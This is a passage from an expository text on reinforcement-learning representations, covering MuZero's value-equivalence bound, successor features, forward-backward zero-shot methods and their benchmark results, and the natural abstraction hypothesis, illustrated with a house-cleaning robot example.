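which is zero when $K$ updates in the model leave the true value function unchanged. The proof has three steps:

1. MuZero's loss averages squared errors over individual sampled returns. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the loss is at least as large as the squared errors in the expected rewards and values.
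2. The failure of equivalence is at most the sum of three errors: the error in the agent's current value function $v$, the error in the value that the model predicts after $K$ steps, and the errors in the rewards that it predicts on the way.
3. The last two kinds of error appear directly in the loss. For the first, the distance from $v$ to $V^\pi$ is at most $1/(1 - \gamma^n)$ times the change that $n$ correct updates would make to $v$. The value loss at $k = 0$ covers that change.

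Together these give

$$\| V^\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K V^\pi \|^2 \le C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{MuZero's loss}]$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on the model. The proof simplifies MuZero in several ways. It drops the policy loss, and it uses squared errors, whereas the Atari version of MuZero uses cross-entropy. It treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's, and it averages over the states that the current policy visits in the long run. It also assumes that the largest value error in any state is at most a fixed multiple of the average error, which rules out large mistakes confined to rare states.

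The bound is also loose when outcomes are random. In the example with Low and High, a prediction of 5 equals the average outcome, but each sampled outcome is off by 5, so the squared error stays at 25 however long the agent trains.

A larger gap is that the bound covers only the agent's current policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy. Planning is useful because it can find a better policy, but the theorem does not cover the model's values for that policy. In experiments by He and colleagues, trained MuZero models were less accurate for less familiar policies. To narrow the gap, Grimm and colleagues stored past policies and trained the model to predict their values too, which slightly raised the median score over 57 Atari games.

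### When outcomes are random

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it predicts a single next hidden state. The example with the sure move to Middle suggests why this need not be a serious handicap in a random environment. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the environment and the networks are suitably continuous, a deterministic model can always predict the expected value of the next state correctly for a given value function. When values vary smoothly over a connected space, some state has exactly the expected value, and the model can predict a move to that state.

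This loss can penalise a correct stochastic model more than a wrong deterministic one, because it compares the value of a state sampled from the model with the value of an independently sampled real outcome. Suppose the model correctly predicts Low or High with equal probability. Half the time, the two samples disagree and the squared error is 100, so the average is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 4 has an average squared error of only 26, so training would favour it over the correct model. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the variance of the model's own value predictions. The correct model's loss then falls to 25, below the wrong model's 26.

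The correction doesn't repair the value function. When the model draws Low, the real outcome may still be High, so training pulls the values of both states towards 5. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend learning values separately, with a standard method that compares each state only with its own successors. In their tests, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly helped stochastic models on simulated humanoid tasks and made less difference on simulated dog tasks.

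### Results and later agents

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent. R2D2 had no model and used almost twice as much experience. A version of MuZero that reused old data reached 731% with 200 million frames per game, against 431% for the best comparable earlier agent.

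MuZero's learned model was good enough for deep search in Go. Although MuZero had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, it matched AlphaZero, which searches with an exact simulator, when both had up to 10 seconds. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this may be because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

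These results show that an agent can plan at a superhuman level with a model that was not trained to predict observations. They leave open whether such a model is better than one trained to predict them, because MuZero also differed from earlier agents in its search, networks and training targets.

Later agents have kept the value-based core but added other things to predict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes EfficientZero, a 2021 successor that performed strongly on Atari games with very little experience. EfficientZero keeps MuZero's losses and adds one for predicting the next encoding, as in DeepMDP. TD-MPC adapted the approach to robots with continuous actions. In June 2026, *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* presented COMET, which divides the hidden state into slots for objects and trains the model to predict the next state.

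According to Voelcker and colleagues, such additions help because the model can learn useful transitions before the agent has a good value function, for example when rewards are rare. On the humanoid tasks, their agents achieved little without self-prediction. Values alone can therefore be too weak a signal to learn from, even if a fully trained model only needs to get values right.

The two aims can also conflict. When transitions are random, a deterministic model trained on self-prediction learns the average of the possible next encodings, and the value computed from that average can differ from the average value. Suppose the encoder represents Low as 0 and High as 1, and the value network computes $10x^2$ from the encoding $x$, which gives the two states their correct values of 0 and 10. If both are equally likely to come next, the average encoding is 0.5, which has a value of 2.5 instead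 of 5. The two aims agree only if the value is a linear function of the encoding plus a constant.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, prove that a method much like MuZero's finds a nearly optimal controller from a single long run of data. The agent learns its representation and model entirely from costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The proof covers systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, in which the agent gets only noisy measurements of the state.

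Tian and colleagues also found that a model trained to predict only one step ahead may use different coordinates for the hidden state before and after the step, because rotating the coordinates can leave every cost unchanged. To avoid this, they suggest predicting several steps ahead, as MuZero does, or aligning the coordinates separately.

The proof assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. When that holds, learning to predict costs recovers the whole state, apart from the choice of coordinates. The house with the dish reward doesn't meet this condition, because the vase never affects the dish.

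## Representations meant to serve any reward

A robot whose model leaves out a vase has to relearn the house when its owner asks it to look after the vase, even though the rooms, actions and transition probabilities haven't changed. An agent that will face many tasks could instead learn how the world works once and use that knowledge for each new reward. Zhu (2026) argues in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that such an agent should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, rather than a separate model for every task. Experience is also easier to collect this way, because the agent can learn from any record of states and actions, without reward labels.

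### What each extra reward costs

Partition refinement can handle several rewards at once if step 1 groups states only when they match on every reward. For the dish and vase rewards together, step 1 gives four classes, one for each combination of dish and vase. The check on washing then splits both dirty classes by room, which makes six. The robot can still ignore the room once the dish is clean, but if we add a third reward for being in the hall, it has to track the room then too.

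| Rewards to serve | Classes needed |
|---|---|
| Vase | 2 |
| Dish | 3 |
| Dish and vase | 6 |
| Dish, vase, and 1 for each step in the hall | 8 |

The condition on transitions doesn't depend on the reward, so the six classes work for any reward that is constant within each class, not only the two that produced them. One example is a reward of 1 for each step in which the dish is clean and the vase is broken. Every bisimulation likewise works for any reward that is constant within each of its classes.

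If any function of the state may be the reward, no two states can share a class without loss. To prove this, take any two states $s$ and $t$, and let the reward be 1 in $s$ and 0 everywhere else. An agent that starts in $t$ earns nothing until it first reaches $s$, which takes at least one step, and from then on its prospects are those of $s$. So

$$V^*(t) \le \gamma V^*(s)$$

Since $V^*(s)$ is at least 1, the two values differ by at least $1 - \gamma$, so a class that contains both states has the wrong value for at least one of them.

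A wrong value doesn't always lead to a wrong action. If every action has the same outcome probabilities in $s$ and $t$, then the same actions are best in both states for any reward on states. No two states in the house meet this condition, and for every pair, some reward makes different actions best. With the hall reward, for example, the robot should rush in the kitchen but wash in the hall, because washing keeps it there.

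### Storing visits and adding the reward later

The way round this result is to keep the states apart but arrange what the agent knows so that the reward comes in last. The oldest method is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the expected discounted number of visits to each state $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and follows a policy $\pi$:

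$$M^\pi(s, s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s'\} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Take a chain in which state A leads to B, and B leads to itself forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From A, the agent visits A once, now, and then B at every later step, which adds up to $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. From B it makes 10 discounted visits to B and none to A. The value of each state is then a single multiplication:

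$$\begin{pmatrix} V(A) \\ V(B) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} R(A) \\ R(B) \end{pmatrix}$$

A reward of 1 in B alone gives A a value of 9 and B a value of 10. If the reward changes to 5 in A and −1 in B, the values become −4 and −10. The agent can compute these new values without learning anything more about the chain.

This saves computation, but it doesn't compress anything. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) shows that inverting the table recovers the policy's exact transition probabilities. The table also covers only one policy, so it can evaluate that policy but can't find the best one. In principle the robot could store a table for each of the house's 6,561 deterministic policies and, for any reward, pick the policy with the highest values, but this is infeasible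 for anything much larger than the house.

### Successor features

André Barreto and colleagues made the idea practical in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe each state by a short list of features $\phi(s)$ and assume that every reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$. The agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature, $\psi^\pi(s, a)$, and the value of an action is $\psi^\pi(s, a)^\top w$. The successor representation is the special case with one feature per state (*Predictive representations*, 2024).

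Suppose there are two features, one that is 1 when the dish is clean and one that is 1 when the vase is whole, and each is 0 otherwise. Starting from (hall, dirty, whole), a robot that rushes to the kitchen, washes the dish and stays there has feature totals of (8.1, 1). One that keeps walking until it gets to the kitchen has about (7.9, 10). Rushing scores higher under the dish reward, which has weights (1, 0), by 8.1 to 7.9, but raising the vase weight to 0.1 puts walking ahead by 8.9 to 8.2.

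An agent with several stored policies can also combine them by taking the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues bound the loss from doing this on a new task, and the bound is small if that task's weights are close to those of a task the agent has already solved.

The guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features, as *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes for a recent version of the method. For other rewards, one can use the closest fit, but this can work badly. For example, if all eight states count equally, the closest fit to the hall reward gives a weight of one third to the clean dish and one third to the whole vase. The robot would then leave the hall, wash the dish and avoid breaking anything, although its reward is for standing in the hall.

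*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) derives the best features for three models of future tasks: dense random rewards, a reward in a single random state, and several scattered rewards. In all three cases, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of a certain matrix, which are patterns over the states that the matrix only rescales. The derivation assumes that the policies are kept fairly random. These features are a sensible default when the designer has no idea which tasks are coming, though a designer who knows something about those tasks could choose better ones.

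Lehnert and Littman look for a representation that serves more than one reward but not necessarily all rewards. They call a representation reward-predictive if it is enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. A representation that predicts only values, by contrast, may depend on a particular policy. Their example is a three-by-three grid with a reward for entering the right-hand column. An agent that tracks only its column predicts every sequence of rewards correctly. It can keep the same three classes of states, one for each column, if the reward moves to the left-hand column, but not if it moves to a corner. Bisimulation is always reward-predictive, so calling a partition reward-predictive is another way of saying that it serves a family of tasks. Lehnert and Littman add that the family can include tasks with different transitions, as long as the same states remain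 equivalent.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, let the agent learn the features and the policies together, without rewards. Their forward-backward representation, or FB, consists of two functions, $F$ and $B$, which both output $d$ numbers, and a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each vector $z$ of $d$ numbers. For rewards that depend only on the state, the two conditions are

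$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') = F(s, a, z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s, a, z)^\top z$$

The left-hand side of the first condition is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi_z$. The factor $\rho(s')$ is the fraction of the training data in which the agent is in $s'$. Roughly, $F$ describes where the agent is going and $B$ describes how a state can be reached.

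When a reward arrives, the agent turns it into a task vector by averaging the reward times $B$ over the data:

$$z_R = \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\, R(s')\, B(s')$$

It then follows $\pi_{z_R}$, with no planning and no further training. The proof that this policy is optimal is short:

1. The value of an action under any policy is the number of visits to each state times the reward there, added up over the states.
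2. Substituting the first condition into that sum gives $Q^{\pi_z}(s, a) = F(s, a, z)^\top z_R$.
3. Now set $z = z_R$. The value becomes $F(s, a, z_R)^\top z_R$, which is exactly the score that $\pi_{z_R}$ maximises.
4. So $\pi_{z_R}$ takes the best action in every state according to its own values. Those values satisfy the Bellman equation for optimal behaviour, which has only one solution.

Here is a small case. At a fork, going left leads to state L for good and going right leads to state R for good. The data contain the fork, L and R equally often, and $\gamma = 0.9$. With $d = 3$, let $B$ have a 3 in the position of its own state and zeros elsewhere. Then $F$ is (1, 9, 0) for going left and (1, 0, 9) for going right. A reward of 2 in L and 5 in R gives $z_R = (0, 2, 5)$, so the scores are 18 and 45, and the agent goes right. (In general $F$ depends on $z$, but the fork offers only one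 decision.)

Training uses a consistency condition like the one for ordinary values, in which visits from this step equal one visit to the present state plus $\gamma$ times the visits from the next step. The agent picks $z$ at random and adjusts $F$ and $B$ until recorded steps satisfy the condition, which amounts to training on random rewards. If, for every starting state and action, the factorisation's average error over the data is at most $\epsilon$, the policy's value is within $3\epsilon/(1 - \gamma)$ of optimal for rewards no larger than 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 0.3.

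### A short task vector merges rewards

The theorem requires a large $d$. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is 24 in the house. If rewards depend only on the state, the house needs only eight dimensions, which is again the number of states. In a continuous world, an exact representation needs infinitely many dimensions, so no network can implement it.

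Suppose the robot has only two. Let the first number in $B$ be 1 for a clean dish and −1 for a dirty one, and the second be 1 for a whole vase and −1 for a broken one, and let all eight states be equally common in the data. Then these are the task vectors:

| Reward of 1 in | Task vector |
|---|---|
| Every state with a clean dish | (0.5, 0) |
| Every state with a whole vase | (0, 0.5) |
| (hall, clean, whole) only | (0.125, 0.125) |
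| (kitchen, clean, whole) only | (0.125, 0.125) |
| Every state in the hall | (0, 0) |

Although the robot can distinguish all eight states, it can't distinguish the third reward from the fourth, so it behaves the same way for both. The method encodes the hall reward as a vector of zeros, so every action scores 0. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as if it were zero. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach show that the errors can be arbitrarily large. If the hall reward were a thousand times larger, for example, the true values would also be a thousand times larger, but the predicted values would still be zero.

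A state abstraction merges states and a short task vector merges rewards, so with either one the agent does well on some tasks at the expense of others. With FB, the choice of tasks is harder to see because nobody specifies it directly. It follows from $d$, the data and how training uses them. Touati and Ollivier found that their learned representations preserved long-range behaviour but blurred rewards locally, so the agent does better when asked to cross the maze than when asked to stand on one particular tile.

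A designer can also make the choice explicitly. Touati and Ollivier suggest training $B$ on only the part of the state that rewards are likely to depend on. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, they used the player's position. $F$ must still take in the full state, just as the robot needs information about which room it is in even if every reward depends only on the dish. The theorem still holds for every reward that depends only on the chosen part, linear or not.

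Some goals also cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) consider an agent with one state and two actions whose goal is to use both actions equally often. The right policy is to choose at random, but FB may produce only policies that always choose the same action, because such a policy is enough to maximise any sum of rewards. Their version of FB favours randomness during training and then searches over $z$ for the best policy.

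### Zero-shot results

This setting is generally called zero-shot reinforcement learning. The agent trains without the test rewards, then must act well on a new reward straight away, without planning, fine-tuning or heavy computation.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained an FB model in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom, and then ran it on the real robot. The same model accepts a reward, a target pose or a motion to copy. For a reward, $z$ is the average described above. For a target pose, $z$ is $B$ evaluated at that pose. For a motion, $z$ changes from moment to moment and is the sum of $B$ over the next few frames. Because $z$ is linear in the reward, instructions can be added together. When given the sum of a reward for walking backwards and a reward for raising its arms, the robot did both at once.

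In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the version they deployed with an idealised one that had full information and fixed physics. The deployed version was 2.47% worse at copying motions, 10.65% worse at reaching poses and 25.86% worse at maximising rewards. Reward maximisation, where the drop was largest, is the kind of task the theorem is about. They attribute this drop partly to their sparse rewards, which leave little room for error. Their tests on the real robot were qualitative.

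BFM-Zero also favours some behaviours over others. Its training includes a bonus for moving like the people in 40 motion-capture recordings and penalties for unsafe movements. Li and colleagues write that the range of skills depends on those recordings. When the model handles a new situation poorly, searching for a better $z$ can help. With a 4 kg weight on its torso, the robot tried to stand on one leg and failed within 5 seconds. After such a search, it balanced for more than 15 seconds with the networks unchanged.

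Most other results come from ExORL, a benchmark of reward-free data that exploration algorithms collected from simulated robots. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach used it to test a fix for a circularity in FB. The standard convergence proof fails for FB because $F$ and the policies depend on each other, and in a problem with three states and three actions FB still had visible errors after 100,000 training steps. Their one-step version learns only the visits of the policy that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once. The average score rose from 246 to 645 on a four-legged robot and from 271 to 378 on a running robot, but fell from 400 to 379 on a two-legged walker. The one-step version is more stable, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal because one round of improvement may not reach the best policy.

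Poor data do more damage than any of this. If the data never show what happens when the agent goes left in some state, $F$ still outputs numbers for going left. Since the policy takes the action with the highest score, it will go left whenever that action's score is too high. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward action from a dataset and asked for policies that reach two different goals. FB reached neither goal, while a version that lowers the values of unseen actions reached both. Jeen also found that FB's predicted values rose as the data became scarcer and less varied, while its performance was poor.

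Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the visit counts that trained FB models predict and found many negative ones, which are impossible. Their method, BREEZE, estimates values only from actions in the data, keeps its policies close to those actions and uses more expressive networks. These are scores on data from one exploration algorithm, first with the full dataset and then with a random sample of 100,000 steps:

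| Robot | Method | Full data | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | FB | 661 | 264 |
| Two-legged walker | BREEZE | 693 | 525 |
| Four-legged robot | FB | 671 | 176 |
| Four-legged robot | BREEZE | 725 | 474 |

With plenty of data, FB and BREEZE score similarly. With little data, FB's score drops by 60% on the walker and 74% on the four-legged robot, while BREEZE's drops by 24% and 35%. BREEZE takes more computation.

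Uneven coverage causes a separate problem when the agent works out $z$. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this step is a linear regression of the reward on the features in $B$. The regression fits best where the data are dense, and a low-dimensional $F$ can't compensate for this, though an exact one would. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, show the problem in a ring-shaped world where most of the data lie near the inner edge. When the reward was shaped like a cross or a square, FB reconstructed a smooth blur. Their method, ZOL, recovered the shapes from the same $F$ and $B$ by reweighting the data according to how often the candidate policy would visit each state.

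ZOL's gain on larger tasks was modest. It raised the average over 16 ExORL tasks from 592.5 to 627.2, and the average success rate on long mazes and manipulation tasks from 0.45 to 0.47. Both methods failed almost completely at rearranging two cubes.

These scores are easier to compare within a paper than between papers. On the same four tasks with the four-legged robot, FB averages 246 in one of these studies, about 441 in another and 671 in the third, which reports the best point reached during training. The gaps between implementations of FB are as large as most of the improvements over it.

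### Keeping what the agent can control

Another approach is to keep the structure of bisimulation but replace the reward with something that is always available. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, use control. They first train an encoder $\psi$ that keeps just enough about two successive states to infer which action the agent took between them. Their action-bisimulation distance then has $\psi$ where the bisimulation metric has the reward:

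$$d(s, t) = (1 - c)\, \|\psi(s) - \psi(t)\|_1 + \frac{c}{|A|} \sum_a W_d\big(T(\cdot \mid s, a),\, T(\cdot \mid t, a)\big)$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight of later steps. The second term averages over all actions, so the distance does not depend on a particular policy, and the agent can learn it from random behaviour.

In the house example, the second term separates states that $\psi$ alone can merge. While the robot is in the hall, the state of the dish doesn't change what any action does, so $\psi$ can ignore the dish there. In the kitchen, the dish matters because washing changes it. The dish stays dirty or clean when the robot moves from the hall to the kitchen, so the second term separates hall states that differ only in the dish. The robot controls everything in this house, so action-bisimulation keeps all eight states. It would drop a television that plays regardless of what the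 robot does.

Rudolph and colleagues tested the method on navigation in a grid, in a maze with and without video backgrounds, and in 3D scans of real buildings. Agents that started from this encoder learned new tasks from less experience than agents that started from other encoders or from scratch. The simpler encoder $\psi$, which lacks the second term, also performed surprisingly well.

Control is still a substitute for a reward, and an encoder that keeps only what the agent can control can lose information the task needs. Suppose the robot's job is to bring in the laundry before it rains. The robot can't influence the weather, so the encoder isn't trained to keep information about the clouds, but the best action depends on them. Dropping what the agent can't control is safe if the reward doesn't depend on it, or if it only adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does.

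### Predicting observations

A world model that predicts the agent's next observation would keep information about the clouds. Generative world models, such as those that produce video of what will happen next, make this kind of prediction. Zhu contrasts them with models that predict only the next internal encoding, as most of the value-based agents do. An observation-predicting model is trained without rewards, and it can learn from video that was not recorded for robots. Theorems about agents with many goals also suggest that such agents must have some model of this kind, however they are trained.

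Touati and Ollivier point out, however, that an agent with a model still has to plan afresh for each new reward, and that errors build up when it predicts long sequences of states. FB avoids both problems by directly storing how often the agent visits states over the long run.

Predicting everything also runs into the problem that motivated value equivalence, which is limited capacity. If the loss is the average error over an image's pixels, a vase that covers 1% of the image accounts for only 1% of the pixels in that average, while a television may account for 20%. Rudolph and colleagues note that encoders trained to reconstruct images can miss small details, even the movement of the agent itself. Zhu accepts that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, only those useful for prediction and decisions. A pixel loss instead weights objects by their size in the image,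 and experiments that train the same agent with different losses can measure how much this matters.

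## The case that capable learners converge on the same abstractions whatever their goals

No agent in a large world can keep every detail that some reward might need, so it has to leave most of them out. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself largely settles which few are worth keeping, and capable learners will find them whatever they want. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, splits the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

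- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. A mechanic who wants the machine to run and a saboteur who wants it to jam both need to know that angle.

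### What survives at a distance

Most influences pass through many intermediate steps, and each step adds noise. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a long line, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. After 10 steps the message is right 91% of the time, after 100 steps 57%, and after 500 steps it is hardly better than a coin toss. The message can last through any number of steps only if everyone copies it perfectly.

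Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this. It concerns a sequence of variables $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$ in which each one directly affects only the next. $M_0$ might be the state of a machine, and the later variables might be successive layers of air around it. The information that $M_n$ carries about $M_0$ can't increase as $n$ grows, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, the remaining information passes almost intact from each variable to the next, so both support almost the same predictions about $M_0$.

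Chaos is one reason so little information remains. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions and velocities grows until old measurements of them are useless. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so they remain useful for prediction much later.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth argues that the agents that matter to us mostly have goals about things far away, which they can affect only through quantities whose influence travels that far. He acknowledges that the mathematics doesn't yet deal with agents explicitly.

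The telephone theorem alone is weak support for the hypothesis. A reader's comment, *Uncharitable Summary*, calls the mathematics "pretty tautological" because it mostly amounts to the fact that one can't keep losing information forever. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, prove the theorem formally but point out that it doesn't show that the surviving summary is small. The theorem also describes only the limit of infinite distance, while many useful concepts work at moderate distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it, but noise wipes out information about that speed long before it could reach another galaxy.

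Which information survives also depends on the direction it travels. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines a house with one antenna that broadcasts an episode of *The Simpsons* and another, pointing elsewhere, that broadcasts the occupants' heart rates. Wentworth agrees that different directions can give different abstractions.

### Natural latents

A later version of the theory needs no chain of layers. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable, which is a quantity that an agent's model uses to explain how the parts are related. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

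- Mediation: for an agent that knows the latent, learning $X_1$ doesn't help to predict $X_2$.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

The main example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated regions. Both regions have the same temperature, and each contains enough molecules to estimate it. For a simple gas at 300 kelvin, the average energy of a thousand molecules gives the temperature to within about 8 kelvin, and that of a million molecules gives it to within about a quarter of a kelvin. So redundancy holds approximately, and more closely for larger regions. Mediation holds because, once the temperature is known, the exact velocities in one region don't help predict those in the other.

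Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two regions but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. The proof takes four steps:

1. By redundancy, Alice can compute her latent from either region, so $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.
2. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once Bob's latent is known, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
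3. But these two quantities are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant.
4. So each value of Bob's latent leaves only one possible value for Alice's.

Bob may track far more than temperature, but his latent must contain enough information to recover it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can be sure of recovering a latent from any choice of Bob's only if she can compute it from each region separately. This is because Bob could choose the full state of either region as his latent, since either one satisfies mediation.

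The result allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two majorities nearly always match unless the bias is close to one half. Knowing the flips in the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the majority.

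Goals don't appear in the theorem, but its assumptions exclude many of the agents in earlier sections. Bob has to predict both parts of the world correctly and explain everything that connects them, while a robot with the dish reward doesn't need to predict the vase.

If the robot in the house only walks for ten steps, the dish and the vase don't change, but the robot ends up in its original room with a probability of 50.3%, so its starting room is almost irrelevant to its later state. The condition of the dish and the vase is therefore approximately a natural latent between the two times. The best abstraction for the dish reward differs from this latent because it drops the vase and, while the dish is dirty, keeps the room.

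The robot's behaviour also affects what information about the starting state remains. If it chooses among all three actions at random, it will eventually wash the dish and break the vase, and its state will then contain no information about how either started.

Chan and colleagues identify two further gaps, which also apply to natural latents. One is that the results depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both left of a line or both right of it. We can tell which side they are on from either particle's position, so that fact is redundant. But we could also describe the system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them. Then we can tell the side only from the midpoint, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into variables.

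The other gap is that one latent can determine another even when there is no practical way to compute the second from the first. An encrypted message, for example, can determine the original text and still be useless to someone without the key. So Bob's model might contain the temperature in a form that Alice could never find.

Convergence itself remains unproved. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited capacity will tend to keep only the smallest summary that connects its observations, and that a natural latent, where one exists, is that summary. This expectation about learners is plausible, but it is not a theorem. Other results, including the good regulator theorem from cybernetics and a 2026 theorem on the convergence of decision-relevant partitions, start from what an agent has to achieve.

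### Different ends, shared means

Another argument for convergence is that many different goals call for the same means, such as resources, information and general-purpose tools. This pattern is known as instrumental convergence. A vaccine maker and a fireworks maker both need electricity, money and reliable suppliers, so their planners need many of the same concepts.

The argument is strongest for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. In a game where players learn how to win only near the end, a good player has to prepare for many possible endings. Similarly, a robot in the house that will learn only later whether it has the dish reward or the vase reward needs the six classes that serve both. Two such robots can share those six classes even if they end up with different rewards.

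But this covers only the means to a goal, and an agent may still need special concepts for the goal itself. Someone who keeps a kosher diet has to sort animals by whether religious law permits eating them, a distinction that a farmer with no interest in the law can do without. An agent can learn another's concepts when they become useful, as a farmer who wants to sell to observant customers will. That can be difficult if the other agent's goal is unknown. A concept built on many unfamiliar ones is also hard to learn, even if it is perfectly natural.

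Instrumental convergence makes it likely that agents with broad, long-term goals will learn largely overlapping abstractions. It gives no reason to expect complete overlap, and it is only a weak argument for overlap when an agent has a narrow task.

### Does the world choose the summary, or the observer?

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes shared abstractions almost entirely to similarities between the learners. On this view, two systems will use the same concepts if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. With so many conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

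The essay isolates the effect of goals with a thought experiment. Two agents that differ only in their goals can each move a cursor around a grid of 36 pixels and flip the colour of the pixel under it. Both have to use short programs, so neither can store a separate rule for every pixel. Agent A wants the top half black and the bottom half white. Agent B wants the outer rim white and the inner square black. A's program needs to distinguish top from bottom, and B's needs to distinguish rim from interior. Each half of the grid contains 10 rim pixels and 8 inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim.

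In a comment on the essay, Wentworth accepted this kind of test but not the example. He wrote that a lack of convergence between agents with different goals would count against the hypothesis, but only if the goals reward fairly general capabilities and the agents achieve them. Narrower agents may use different subsets of the natural abstractions, but the hypothesis still predicts that they choose from a limited, discrete set rather than a continuous range.

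This reply makes the hypothesis much easier to reconcile with reward-relative abstraction. The dish robot and the vase robot can group states differently while both using ordinary variables such as rooms, dishes and vases. The reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because one can always describe an agent that fails to converge as too narrow. Testing the hypothesis would require an independent measure of generality and a list of natural abstractions drawn up in advance. According to Chan and colleagues, no theorem so far shows that the set of natural abstractions is discrete.

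Another commenter suggested putting both agents on the same board. A would then have to predict B's moves, so it would need the concepts of rim and interior too. The argument holds only if B's moves affect what A wants. The essay makes a similar point about honeybees, which dance to show other bees where to find flowers. People can learn to read the dances, but only those who cared about the subject did, and it took them years of study.

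The same problem arises with the gas. Pressure is a useful summary for someone inflating a tyre, but not for someone who wants to locate a particular molecule. Which summary is useful therefore seems to depend on which large-scale quantities one wants to track.

Defenders answer that an agent can't track whatever it chooses. Because the gas is chaotic, no feasible measurement of it now will predict the molecule's position much later any better than pressure, temperature and volume do. These three may not help predict some features of that position, but no other available summary does either. So the world limits which summaries work, even for an agent with an unusual goal.

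Under this answer, the best summary still depends on what the observer can measure. Wentworth expects this dependence to weaken as capabilities grow. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they have built instruments that detect them and now use both concepts. An agent could also avoid abstractions altogether by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Wentworth claims that any reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient uses natural abstractions.

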